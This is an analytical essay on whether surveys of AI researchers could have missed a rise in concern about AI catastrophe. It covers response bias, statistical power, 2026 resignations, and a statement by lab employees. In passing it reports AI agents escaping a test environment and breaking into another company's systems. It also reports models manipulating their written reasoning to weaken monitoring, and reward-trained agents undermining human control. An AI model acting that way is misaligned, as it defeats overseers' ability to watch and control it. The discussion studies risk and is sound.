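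Hinton's 2026 estimate of 10–20% falls between the median for the field and the median for these safety leaders. Journalists who interview safety specialists and well-known researchers who changed their minds will therefore hear higher estimates than a typical conference author would give. If opinion is now shifting inside the leading companies, surveys like the London team's may be slow to show it, because more than three quarters of that survey's respondents work at universities.

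## Could the surveys have missed a shift?

Critics of ESPAI have mostly attacked its best-known figure, the median 5% chance of catastrophe, but the bellwether claim depends on whether estimates rose between 2022 and 2023. If worried researchers were over-represented to the same degree in both waves, the 5% would be too high, but a rise in worry would still have shown up. The surveys could have missed a change only if their errors differed between waves or their measure was too coarse to detect it.

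Most of the objections therefore cast more doubt on the surveys' estimates of the level of concern than on the trend. ESPAI could easily have missed a shift among 3% of researchers. It could have missed a shift among 10% only if the 2023 respondents differed from the 2022 respondents in ways for which there is little evidence.

### Researchers who refused or regretted answering

About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not respond, and some had reasons connected with their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine learning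 researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had the more ordinary reason that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people eager to be heard.

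A commenter on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought the 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about the field, and noted that JAMA, a leading medical journal, asks for more than 60%. The commenter suggested paying a smaller group $100 each. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Grace and colleagues also cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and suggests about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, so 15% is fairly normal. The results could still be biased if people worried about AI risk were more likely to answer than others.

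AI Impacts has a little evidence on how many people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In the 2024 wave, it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Only 12 used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace takes this as a hint that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, though she thinks that is unlikely.

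Suppose it did. Suppose also that all of those people would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, and that the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. Then the true share who put the chance at 10% or more in 2023 would have been about 35%, not 38%.

When sceptics refuse to take a survey, the field looks more worried than it is. This could hide a rise in worry only if sceptics refused less often in 2023 than in 2022. It seems more likely that they refused more often, since earlier waves had attracted a lot of publicity and more sceptics would have known what to expect.

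### How much the bias would have to change

About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. In the same discussion, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that if such people were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, the true share might be only 20%.

If worried researchers were three times as likely as everyone else to answer a survey, a true share of 18% would appear as about 40% of respondents. In general, if p is the true share of worried researchers and r is how many times as likely they are to answer as everyone else, their share among respondents is rp / (rp + 1 − p).

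Christiano found a threefold difference in response rates implausible, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. He preferred a ratio of about 1.5, roughly the size of the largest differences in response between demographic groups. At that ratio, the true share would be about 31% if worried people were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely. Even a modest bias could therefore put the survey's figure off by about ten points in either direction.

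A constant bias would not have hidden a rise, however. If r had been 3 in both waves and the true share of worried researchers had risen from 18% to 30%, the observed share would have risen from 40% to 56%, a larger increase than the true one. The observed share would have stayed at 40% only if r had fallen to about 1.6.

The table shows what that would mean for every 1,000 researchers invited, using ESPAI's overall response rates of 17% and 15%.

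| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers invited | 182 | 300 |
| Worried researchers who answer | 68 (37%) | 60 (20%) |
| Other researchers invited | 818 | 700 |
| Other researchers who answer | 102 (12%) | 90 (13%) |
| Worried share of all answers | 40% | 40% |

The response rate among worried researchers would have had to fall by almost half while the rate among everyone else hardly changed. People who were already worried would have had to become less likely to answer. If the original 182 had remained three times as likely to answer as the unworried, they would have supplied 44% of the answers even if none of the 118 newly worried people had answered.

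Two changes may have lowered the ratio. Grace varied the payment during the 2022 wave but offered everyone $50 in 2023, and money attracts people who don't care about the subject. ChatGPT may also have made unworried researchers more curious about the future of AI. But neither seems likely to have halved the response rate among worried people.

On the extremely bad outcome question, the change in bias needed to hide a rise in concern would have been even larger, because the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer in both years, the true share fell from 24% to 17%. For the true share to have risen ten points instead, to 34%, worried researchers would have had to be only about 1.2 times as likely as others to answer in 2023. If there was no bias in 2022, a ten-point rise could have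 looked like this fall only if worried researchers were less than half as likely as others to answer in 2023.

### What is known about the people who answered

In October 2025, AI Impacts published Grace's detailed reply to the critics. She points out that the invitation was vague, that people who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering any questions. Counting all of them as unworried would lower the share who put the risk at 10% or more only from 38% to 32%.

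Some researchers may have recognised the organisers. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, but says this was not a careful experiment.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, beyond perhaps a few conversations in which the subject came up. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about AI risk are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so an excess of committed worriers cannot explain this group's 5%.

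This does not deal with the opposite problem, because removing enthusiasts from the sample does not bring back people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject enough to refuse. It also suggests that the typical answer is not firmly held. Christiano considered this a much bigger complication than non-response. He believed that most machine learning researchers had not thought very seriously about AI's impacts but intuitively found a range of bad outcomes plausible.

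The 95% completion rate is also better evidence about the level of concern than about its trend. AI Impacts considers a worst case for 2023 in which the 5% who left early were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the published answers, which are both still 5%.

Far more people dropped out in 2022. If everyone who skipped the question about extremely bad outcomes that year was among the least worried, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the published answers, which may well have been below 5%. Drop-outs could therefore have hidden a small rise in the median, but even in the worst case they could not have hidden a large rise in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

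Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

Correcting for these differences would probably change the risk estimates very little. Industry researchers and highly cited researchers gave about the same estimates as everyone else. Women gave less extreme answers, but only about one in ten of those invited were women. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates, so having too few of them would make the field look slightly less worried than it was.

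AI Impacts made this comparison only for 2023, so we can't tell from it whether the pattern had changed since 2022. Non-respondents' opinions are also unknown. Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If researchers who responded only for the higher payment gave the same answers as the others, that would be much better evidence against non-response bias than a comparison of citation counts.

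### Questions that invite worrying answers

O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as experts with special access to the future, and that asking them for a probability of extinction left no room for other ways of describing risk. A researcher who would never have raised extinction herself has to give it a number, and any number above zero can end up in a headline about AI wiping out humanity. Dietterich similarly complained that almost any answer to the questions that assume HLMI could support an alarming conclusion.

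Scientific American also reported suspicions about AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce the bias that critics suspect.

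Grace says her team tests the wording of its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. She also told Scientific American that if most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, at least one survey should establish that. Her case is strongest against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, because even uncertain guesses from thousands of researchers disprove it. It is weaker as a defence of the 5% figure's accuracy, since changes in wording can move the mean by as much as ten points.

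A slanted question can still reveal a change in opinion if the slant stays the same. AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, but in 2023 half the respondents considered everyday harms first, which may have lowered some of their answers. AI Impacts chose that half at random, so anyone could estimate the effect by comparing the two groups in the published data.

ESPAI would miss one kind of shift. O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, argue that surveys of predictions mask researchers' uncertainty. Someone might have written 5% in 2022 because she had no idea, and 5% in 2023 because she had reached that estimate after months of reading about the subject. The field could have come to take the risk more seriously in this way without raising its estimate.

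### Small probabilities in a percentage box

People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the probability of extinction. One version of the question asked for a percentage. Another gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates in the second version were hundreds of thousands of times lower.

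Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this explains ESPAI's 5%. A person who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere while the ones near 5% were confused attempts to express tiny chances. She knows of only one study that has found the effect. If comparing AI with other unlikely dangers generally lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give lower numbers, but in ESPAI they give somewhat higher ones.

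According to Grace and colleagues, AI specialists in the same forecasting project debated the question, then gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They answered in percentages, so this cannot settle the argument about format, but debate did not reduce their estimates to one in a million. Superforecasters in the project gave a median of 0.38%.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treated the published median as an upper bound on the true one. This seems reasonable, since people who believe the chance is 2% or 3% could easily round it up to 5% in a questionnaire that takes 15 minutes.

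The format could also hide changes among people who consider a catastrophe very unlikely. A researcher whose estimate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand might write 1% both times. But a researcher who came to agree with Hinton, who said that he now saw "a significant chance" of extinction, would be unlikely to keep writing 1%.

Other answer formats also hide changes. Respondents in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from percentage bands, including one for 40–60%, so a move from 41% to 59% would not show up. ESPAI's respondents could enter any number, but so many choose round ones that their answers also fall into a few large groups.

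### How answers bunched at 5% can freeze a median

Suppose 45 of 100 researchers answer below 5%, 15 answer exactly 5%, and 40 answer above 5%. The 50th and 51st answers in ascending order are both 5%, so the median is 5%.

If nine of the researchers below 5% become alarmed and answer 20%, 36 people are now below 5%, 15 are at 5% and 49 are above. The 5% answers occupy places 37 to 51, so the median is still 5%, although nearly a tenth of the group has changed its mind. If one more researcher does the same, the 51st answer is above 5% and the median rises.

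The actual answers to the extremely bad outcome question left much less room in 2022 for opinion to shift without moving the median, since two or three more worried people in every hundred would have raised it. In 2023, only 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, so nearly 12 in every hundred could have moved up to that level without changing the median. An unchanged median is therefore a greater problem when comparing 2023 with later surveys than when comparing 2023 with 2022.

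The evidence from the extinction questions is less clear, because AI Impacts has not reported what share of respondents put the chance at 10% or more in 2022. On the broad version of the question, the 2023 share was 47%. It could have been 37% in 2022, with a median of 5% in both years.

The means provide a partial check. If one researcher in ten had moved from 2% to 20%, the mean would have risen by 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the change across the two repeated extinction questions runs from –3.0 to +2.7 points, so these questions could have missed such a shift. If one in ten had moved from 2% to 50% (Hinton's highest figure, from May 2023), the mean would have risen by 4.8 points. That is well outside the interval, so the results rule out a shift of that size.

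### The smallest shift the samples could show

Larger samples can detect smaller changes. When two groups of n₁ and n₂ people answer, and a share p of them give 10% or more, the smallest difference between the groups that a standard test will usually detect is about

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

"Usually" here means four times out of five, using a test that wrongly detects a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The table shows the formula's results for the 2022 and 2023 samples.

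| Question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Smallest detectable change in the share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 2,704 | about 6 points |
| Extinction, broad version | 149 | 1,321 | about 12 points |
| Extinction, loss of control | 162 | 661 | about 12 points |
| Both extinction questions, averaged | 311 | 1,982 | about 9 points |

The small 2022 samples are the main limit on detecting a shift. Even if AI Impacts had asked an unlimited number of people the broad extinction question in 2023, the smallest detectable change would still have been about 11 points.

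If one researcher in ten had moved from below 10% to above it, the extremely bad outcome question would almost certainly have detected the shift, and the broad extinction question would have detected it about two times in three. If only three in a hundred had moved, the extremely bad outcome question would have detected the shift about one time in four. AI Impacts found about 21,800 authors at the six venues, so 3% of them would be more than 600 people. That many researchers could change their minds, sign letters and talk to journalists without clearly changing ESPAI's results.

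AI Impacts observed a ten-point fall, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. A real rise is very unlikely to have produced that result unless there was also a change in who answered or how they understood the question.

### From two venues to six

The most obvious change in who answered came in 2023, when AI Impacts added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. If authors at the new venues were much less worried, their answers could have hidden a rise in worry among authors at NeurIPS and ICML.

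The 2023 survey's overall result could hide a rise in concern among NeurIPS and ICML researchers only if the other participants were much less concerned. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of all participants, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the share among NeurIPS and ICML researchers was still 48%, as in 2022, the share among the others was only about 24%. If it had risen to 58%, the share among the others would have been about 10%.

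Nothing published suggests a gap that large. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months. Their forecasts for when all occupations would be automated differed by about six years, which is small for a date almost a century away. If the public files record where each person had published, someone with the individual answers could check for a gap on the risk questions directly.

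Mitchell complained that six venues were still too few. She pointed out that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, conferences on AI fairness and ethics. Adding them might well lower the estimates of extinction risk, since many researchers there focus on present harms. But AI Impacts left them out of both waves, so their absence cannot explain why the estimates did not rise.

### Growth and turnover in the field

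Researchers enter and leave the field even when the surveys use the same list of venues. If longstanding researchers had become more worried while unworried newcomers arrived, the overall figures might not have moved.

ChatGPT brought many people into AI, but few of them could have taken part in the 2023 wave, because AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. The earlier wave covered people who had published in 2021, so almost everyone in both groups had chosen their career before the events that alarmed Hinton and Bengio.

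The newer researchers who took part were, if anything, more worried than the others. Among respondents with at least five years in their current field, 54% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The typical respondent had spent about five years in their field, and if roughly half the sample had spent less, the share among that half must have been about 61%. An influx of newer researchers would therefore have raised the overall figure slightly, so it could not have hidden a rise among their more experienced colleagues.

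Turnover makes a greater difference over longer periods. Many of the people who answered in 2022 and 2023 had not yet started working in their area when AI Impacts ran its first wave in 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. If half of the 2022 respondents were newcomers, and 15% of those newcomers gave such answers, the share would have reached 9% even if no established researcher had changed their mind. Newer and older researchers differed only modestly in 2023, so a gap that large is doubtful, but turnover could still account for part of the increase.

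Surveys of recent authors can also miss people who stop publishing. A researcher who became worried in 2023 and moved to a company that publishes little would still have received that year's invitation, provided her old email address worked. She would not have received the next one if AI Impacts again invited only the previous year's authors. If many worried researchers made such a move, the 2024 wave could understate how far worry had spread among the people who were in the field a year earlier.

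## Public attention and public warnings from 2023 to 2026

If researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe stayed level in 2023, the famous warnings may mainly have increased other people's attention to it. Public concern about AI rose sharply that year. In 2026 a second round of warnings reached a huge audience, and two of the four people most associated with it had already been worried for years.

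### What moved among the public in 2023

The Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It asked in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again around the start of August 2023. Stanford University's AI Index counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world. The table shows these figures alongside ESPAI's.

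| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% |
| US adults who had heard a lot about AI | 26% | 33% |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| ESPAI respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| ESPAI respondents who wanted more priority for safety research | 69% | 70% |

Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time, so chance cannot explain a 14-point rise in concern. Most of the rise lasted, with concern at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern also grew more than awareness. The public's opinion therefore changed as well as its attention, while ESPAI's measures of researchers' opinion stayed level or fell.

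Pew's question is about daily life, which weakens the comparison. Someone who worries about their job or privacy counts as concerned even if they have never thought about extinction. AI Impacts didn't ask researchers about everyday harms in 2022, so researchers' concern about those may have risen too. Legislators also had many reasons to mention AI in 2023, and an annual total can't show whether they mentioned it more often before or after Hinton left Google.

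These figures also do not show whether the famous warnings or the new chatbots caused the jump, because both came between Pew's two polls.

Attention to AI risk can grow without anyone changing their mind, as one news story from those months shows. On 3 May 2023, two days after Hinton's departure became public, Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano had worked on AI safety for years. In March, before the wave of warnings, the blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed his estimate as 10–20%, next to 5–10% for the median machine learning researcher. Christiano's two figures are probably answers to different questions, but he was already worried when he gave each of them.

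### The public in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 110 million views, a different measure because one person can view a post several times.

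According to Axios, the panic began when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, often putting them at 10% or 20%. Such estimates were already common among researchers in 2023, when 47% of those who answered ESPAI's broad extinction question gave 10% or more.

Polls from 2026 show widespread unease, but they are little help in working out when it began. Hendrix (2026) collected five of them in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

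| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow or stop development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | Companies should slow or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
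| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because it offered respondents a reason to slow down and a point at which to start again. The 12-point difference between Fox's January poll and The Economist's October poll also can't safely be read as a rise. Both polled registered voters, but Fox asked about the use of AI in the United States and The Economist asked about AI's progress. The Fox poll does show that a majority was uneasy before the summer's events.

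People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily fear extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 names, although Nolan (2026) gave a slightly higher count the day after publication in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

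The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

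A person could sign this without thinking extinction likely. Each signature counts the same, but the comments that some signers added show how much their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that *if* AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about introducing it.

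A few comments do describe a change of mind, mostly about how fast AI is progressing. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. ESPAI respondents had likewise brought their forecasts for HLMI forward in 2023 without raising their estimates of the chance of disaster.

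Some of the most prominent signers had written about the subject before. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who are among the first 20 names, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and two others ten years earlier.

### Who changed their mind in September

The four warnings that drew the most attention in September came within four days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the 6th. Coxon resigned on the 8th, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him on the 9th. Christiano published his own warning that same day, as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Headlines grouped these warnings together, although the four people who gave them have different histories.

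**Evan Hubinger** restated a view he had held for years. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he described the problem he worked on as "the problem of AI existential risk". In November 2025 he posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic, though he also thought most current language models were pretty well aligned. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

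Again, only his view of the timing may have been new. Gaydio, a British radio station, quotes him as saying that the risk from current models is low but that the use of AI to build smarter versions of itself "is happening faster than we thought".

**Paul Christiano** had also been worried for a long time. Chivers calls him "a longstanding believer" in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Christiano reported a change in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), writing that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

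He gave two reasons. The first was that automated AI research might soon speed up its own progress, achieving more in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. The second was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. In theory, this training had long seemed capable of producing agents that undermine human control, and recent incidents suggested to him that it could happen in practice.

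By mid-November, Christiano's figure for the next year had risen from 4% to about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Part of that rise may be noise, since he had warned in September that his numbers were not precise or stable. Also, "takeover" may not mean quite the same as "loss of control".

His estimate of the danger itself may have changed much less. In an interview from the same week in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If almost all of the 10% risk comes from such a system, the chance of a takeover once it exists is about 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or 30%, which lies between the two figures for him from spring 2023. The calculation is rough, because the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown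 and the 10% may not, but it suggests that his alarm grew mostly because he expected such machines sooner.

**Jakub Pachocki's** change of mind is harder to date. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results from training reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. He spent that night wondering how to alert people. This would put his change within months of Hinton's, but he was writing three years later, and the realisation he describes was about capability rather than risk.

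The essay does give newer reasons for worry. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Of the four, he seems the most likely to have revised his view of the danger itself as well as its timing, but nobody can measure the change without an earlier public statement from him.

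**Jacob Coxon** left the AI industry at 27, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training models. The headline of Booth (2026), which ends "Now He's Afraid It Could Kill Us", implies that he changed his mind. But the argument Stanciuc reports is about the companies. Coxon said that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private firms should not be making such decisions alone. He may have come to fear AI in 2026, or he may have feared it when he took the job and later lost faith in his employers. Without a record of what he thought before, he can't be placed in either group.

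None of the four clearly made the change Bengio described in 2023, from thinking the scenarios unrealistic to thinking them a serious risk. A better candidate comes from outside the field. In the summer of 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, then joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, he writes, climate change had been his "anxiety of choice". He began giving the risk more attention before deciding whether to raise his estimate of it, and a survey that asked only for a probability would not have recorded that change.

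### Belief and the willingness to speak

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think AI development may have to slow down. If one in ten of them is willing to say so publicly, a statement gets 30 signatures. If the chief executive then signs and half of the 300 become willing, the number rises fivefold to 150 without anyone changing their mind.

Something like this could well have happened in 2026. Amodei and the research chiefs of OpenAI signed the July statement, so their staff took little risk in adding their names. Schulman said he signed to help "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who worries privately may keep quiet as long as she thinks her colleagues would find her worry odd, and a long public list of signatures removes that reason for silence.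 After Coxon resigned, the heads of the companies also spoke in quick succession. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right.

Employees also have interests that could raise or lower the count. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave staff a reason to keep quiet. But sceptics have long suspected that warnings make the products seem more powerful, a charge Coxon anticipated when he said his post was not a "marketing stunt". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

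Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence that a person means what he says. But counting resignations is a poor way to measure how many people agree with him, because it leaves out those who agree and stay. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and stayed in his job, and two current Anthropic employees also supported Coxon publicly.

### Why company staff are not the field

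The 1,171 signers work for a few companies, and not all of them are researchers. Of the first 20 signers, eight work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. These 20 include a chief strategy officer and a head of public benefit. Most respondents to the London team's 2024 survey, by contrast, worked at universities.

Even if every signer were among the roughly 21,800 authors at ESPAI's six venues, the signers would make up just over 5% of the field. If they had also all raised their answers to the extremely bad outcome question from below 10% to above it, the share of authors answering 10% or more would have risen by about five points. With samples like those of 2022 and 2023, ESPAI would have missed a rise of that size about one time in three.

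The signers' opinions are not independent either, because people at the same company see the same internal results and hear the same arguments. Pachocki expected progress to continue, based on results that outsiders could not check. Company staff may therefore have noticed something before the rest of the field did, but a thousand of their signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be.

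### What a survey of 2026 would need

The simplest test would be another wave of ESPAI with the 2023 questions, the same venues and the same offer of payment. With about 2,700 answers in each wave, a comparison with 2023 would usually detect a change of four percentage points in the share of respondents who give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. For the comparison between 2022 and 2023, the detectable change was about six points. The results would have to include that share, because the median could stay at 5% even if opinion shifted considerably.

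Such a survey still could not show when opinion had moved. A rise since October 2023 might have come with the better models of 2024 and 2025, with the break-in at Hugging Face, or with the warnings that followed it. The unpublished 2024 wave would narrow the period to about two years. AI Impacts could date future changes more precisely by inviting a new random group every month, so that a jump after the next incident or resignation would appear in the results for that month.

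Surveying the 2023 respondents again would show how many had changed their minds in each direction, without newcomers to the field affecting the result. If they replied at the same rate as the 2016 respondents did in 2019, about 660 of the 2,778 would take part, roughly eight times as many as in 2019.

The old questions would not be enough, however, because Hubinger spoke of a decade and Christiano of one year and three years, while ESPAI's only deadline is a century away. A new question should ask for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within ten years, and another should ask for that chance if HLMI arrives within those ten years. If the first answer rose in later waves and the second did not, researchers would be reacting to shorter timelines, as Christiano seems to have done. The surveyors should also ask whether respondents have ever voiced their worry in public and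 whether they would sign a statement today. Without these questions, no one could tell whether researchers had become more worried or just more willing to say so.

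## What a famous change of mind can show about a field

Until a new survey appears, anyone who wants to know what researchers think in 2026 has to guess from what a few famous people have said, much as newspaper readers did in 2023. That guess is less reliable if famous researchers often change their minds when the rest of the field does not.

### Conversions in a moving field and in a still one

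Statisticians use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence supports one explanation over another. Here, it is the probability of seeing these changes of mind if the field is becoming more worried about AI risk, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is not. A ratio of 1 means the changes of mind don't help decide between the two, while a ratio of 3 means they triple the odds that the field is becoming more worried.

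Suppose 40 eminent researchers make up their minds independently, and each has a 5% chance of a publicised conversion in a given year if opinion in the field is stable and a 15% chance if it is shifting. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.) If p is each researcher's chance, the chance of at least one conversion is 1 – (1 – p)⁴⁰. This is 87% when opinion is stable and 99.8% when it is shifting, so a shift makes at least one conversion only about 1.1 times as likely. The table extends the calculation to larger numbers of conversions.

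| Publicised conversions among the 40 | Field still | Field moving | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87% | 99.8% | 1.1 |
| At least two | 60% | 99% | 1.6 |
| At least three | 32% | 95% | 2.9 |
| At least five | 5% | 74% | 15 |

A reader who started at 50% would put the chance that opinion in the field is moving at 53% after hearing of at least one conversion, and at 75% after hearing of at least three. The best-known converts within the field in 2023 were Hinton and Bengio. Hofstadter counts as a third only if the 40 include people from neighbouring subjects.

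The words "at least" suit a reader who has seen two or three names in the news and does not know how many other eminent researchers have quietly changed their minds. If she checked all 40 and found exactly three converts, the evidence would instead favor a still field. A still field produces two conversions on average and a moving one produces six, and exactly three is about 2.3 times as likely in the still field. The 37 people who did not convert are evidence too, though they get little news coverage.

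ESPAI's results can go on the same scale. Suppose that in a "moving" field, a tenth of researchers raised their estimate of extinction risk from 2% to 20%. Counting only sampling error, the tiny change AI Impacts found in the mean answers to its extinction questions favours a still field over that one by about 2.5 to 1, which nearly cancels the ratio of 2.9 from three conversions. If a moving field is instead one in which a tenth of researchers went from 2% to 50%, the same survey result favours a still field by more than 300 to 1, far more than a handful of famous conversions could outweigh.

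### Why the count matters more than the names

Hinton's fame made his conversion feel like strong evidence that opinion in the field was shifting. It would have been stronger evidence for someone who had decided in 2022 to watch only Hinton. In the example, he has a 15% chance of converting if opinion in the field is shifting and a 5% chance if it is not, so for that person the likelihood ratio is 3. Most people did not choose him in advance and would have heard about whichever eminent researcher converted. For them the ratio is 1.1, because the chance that at least one would convert is nearly the same either way.

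The size of the group matters for the same reason. With 200 eminent researchers instead of 40, the chance of at least three conversions would be more than 99% whether or not the field was moving, so hearing about three would be almost no evidence that it was.

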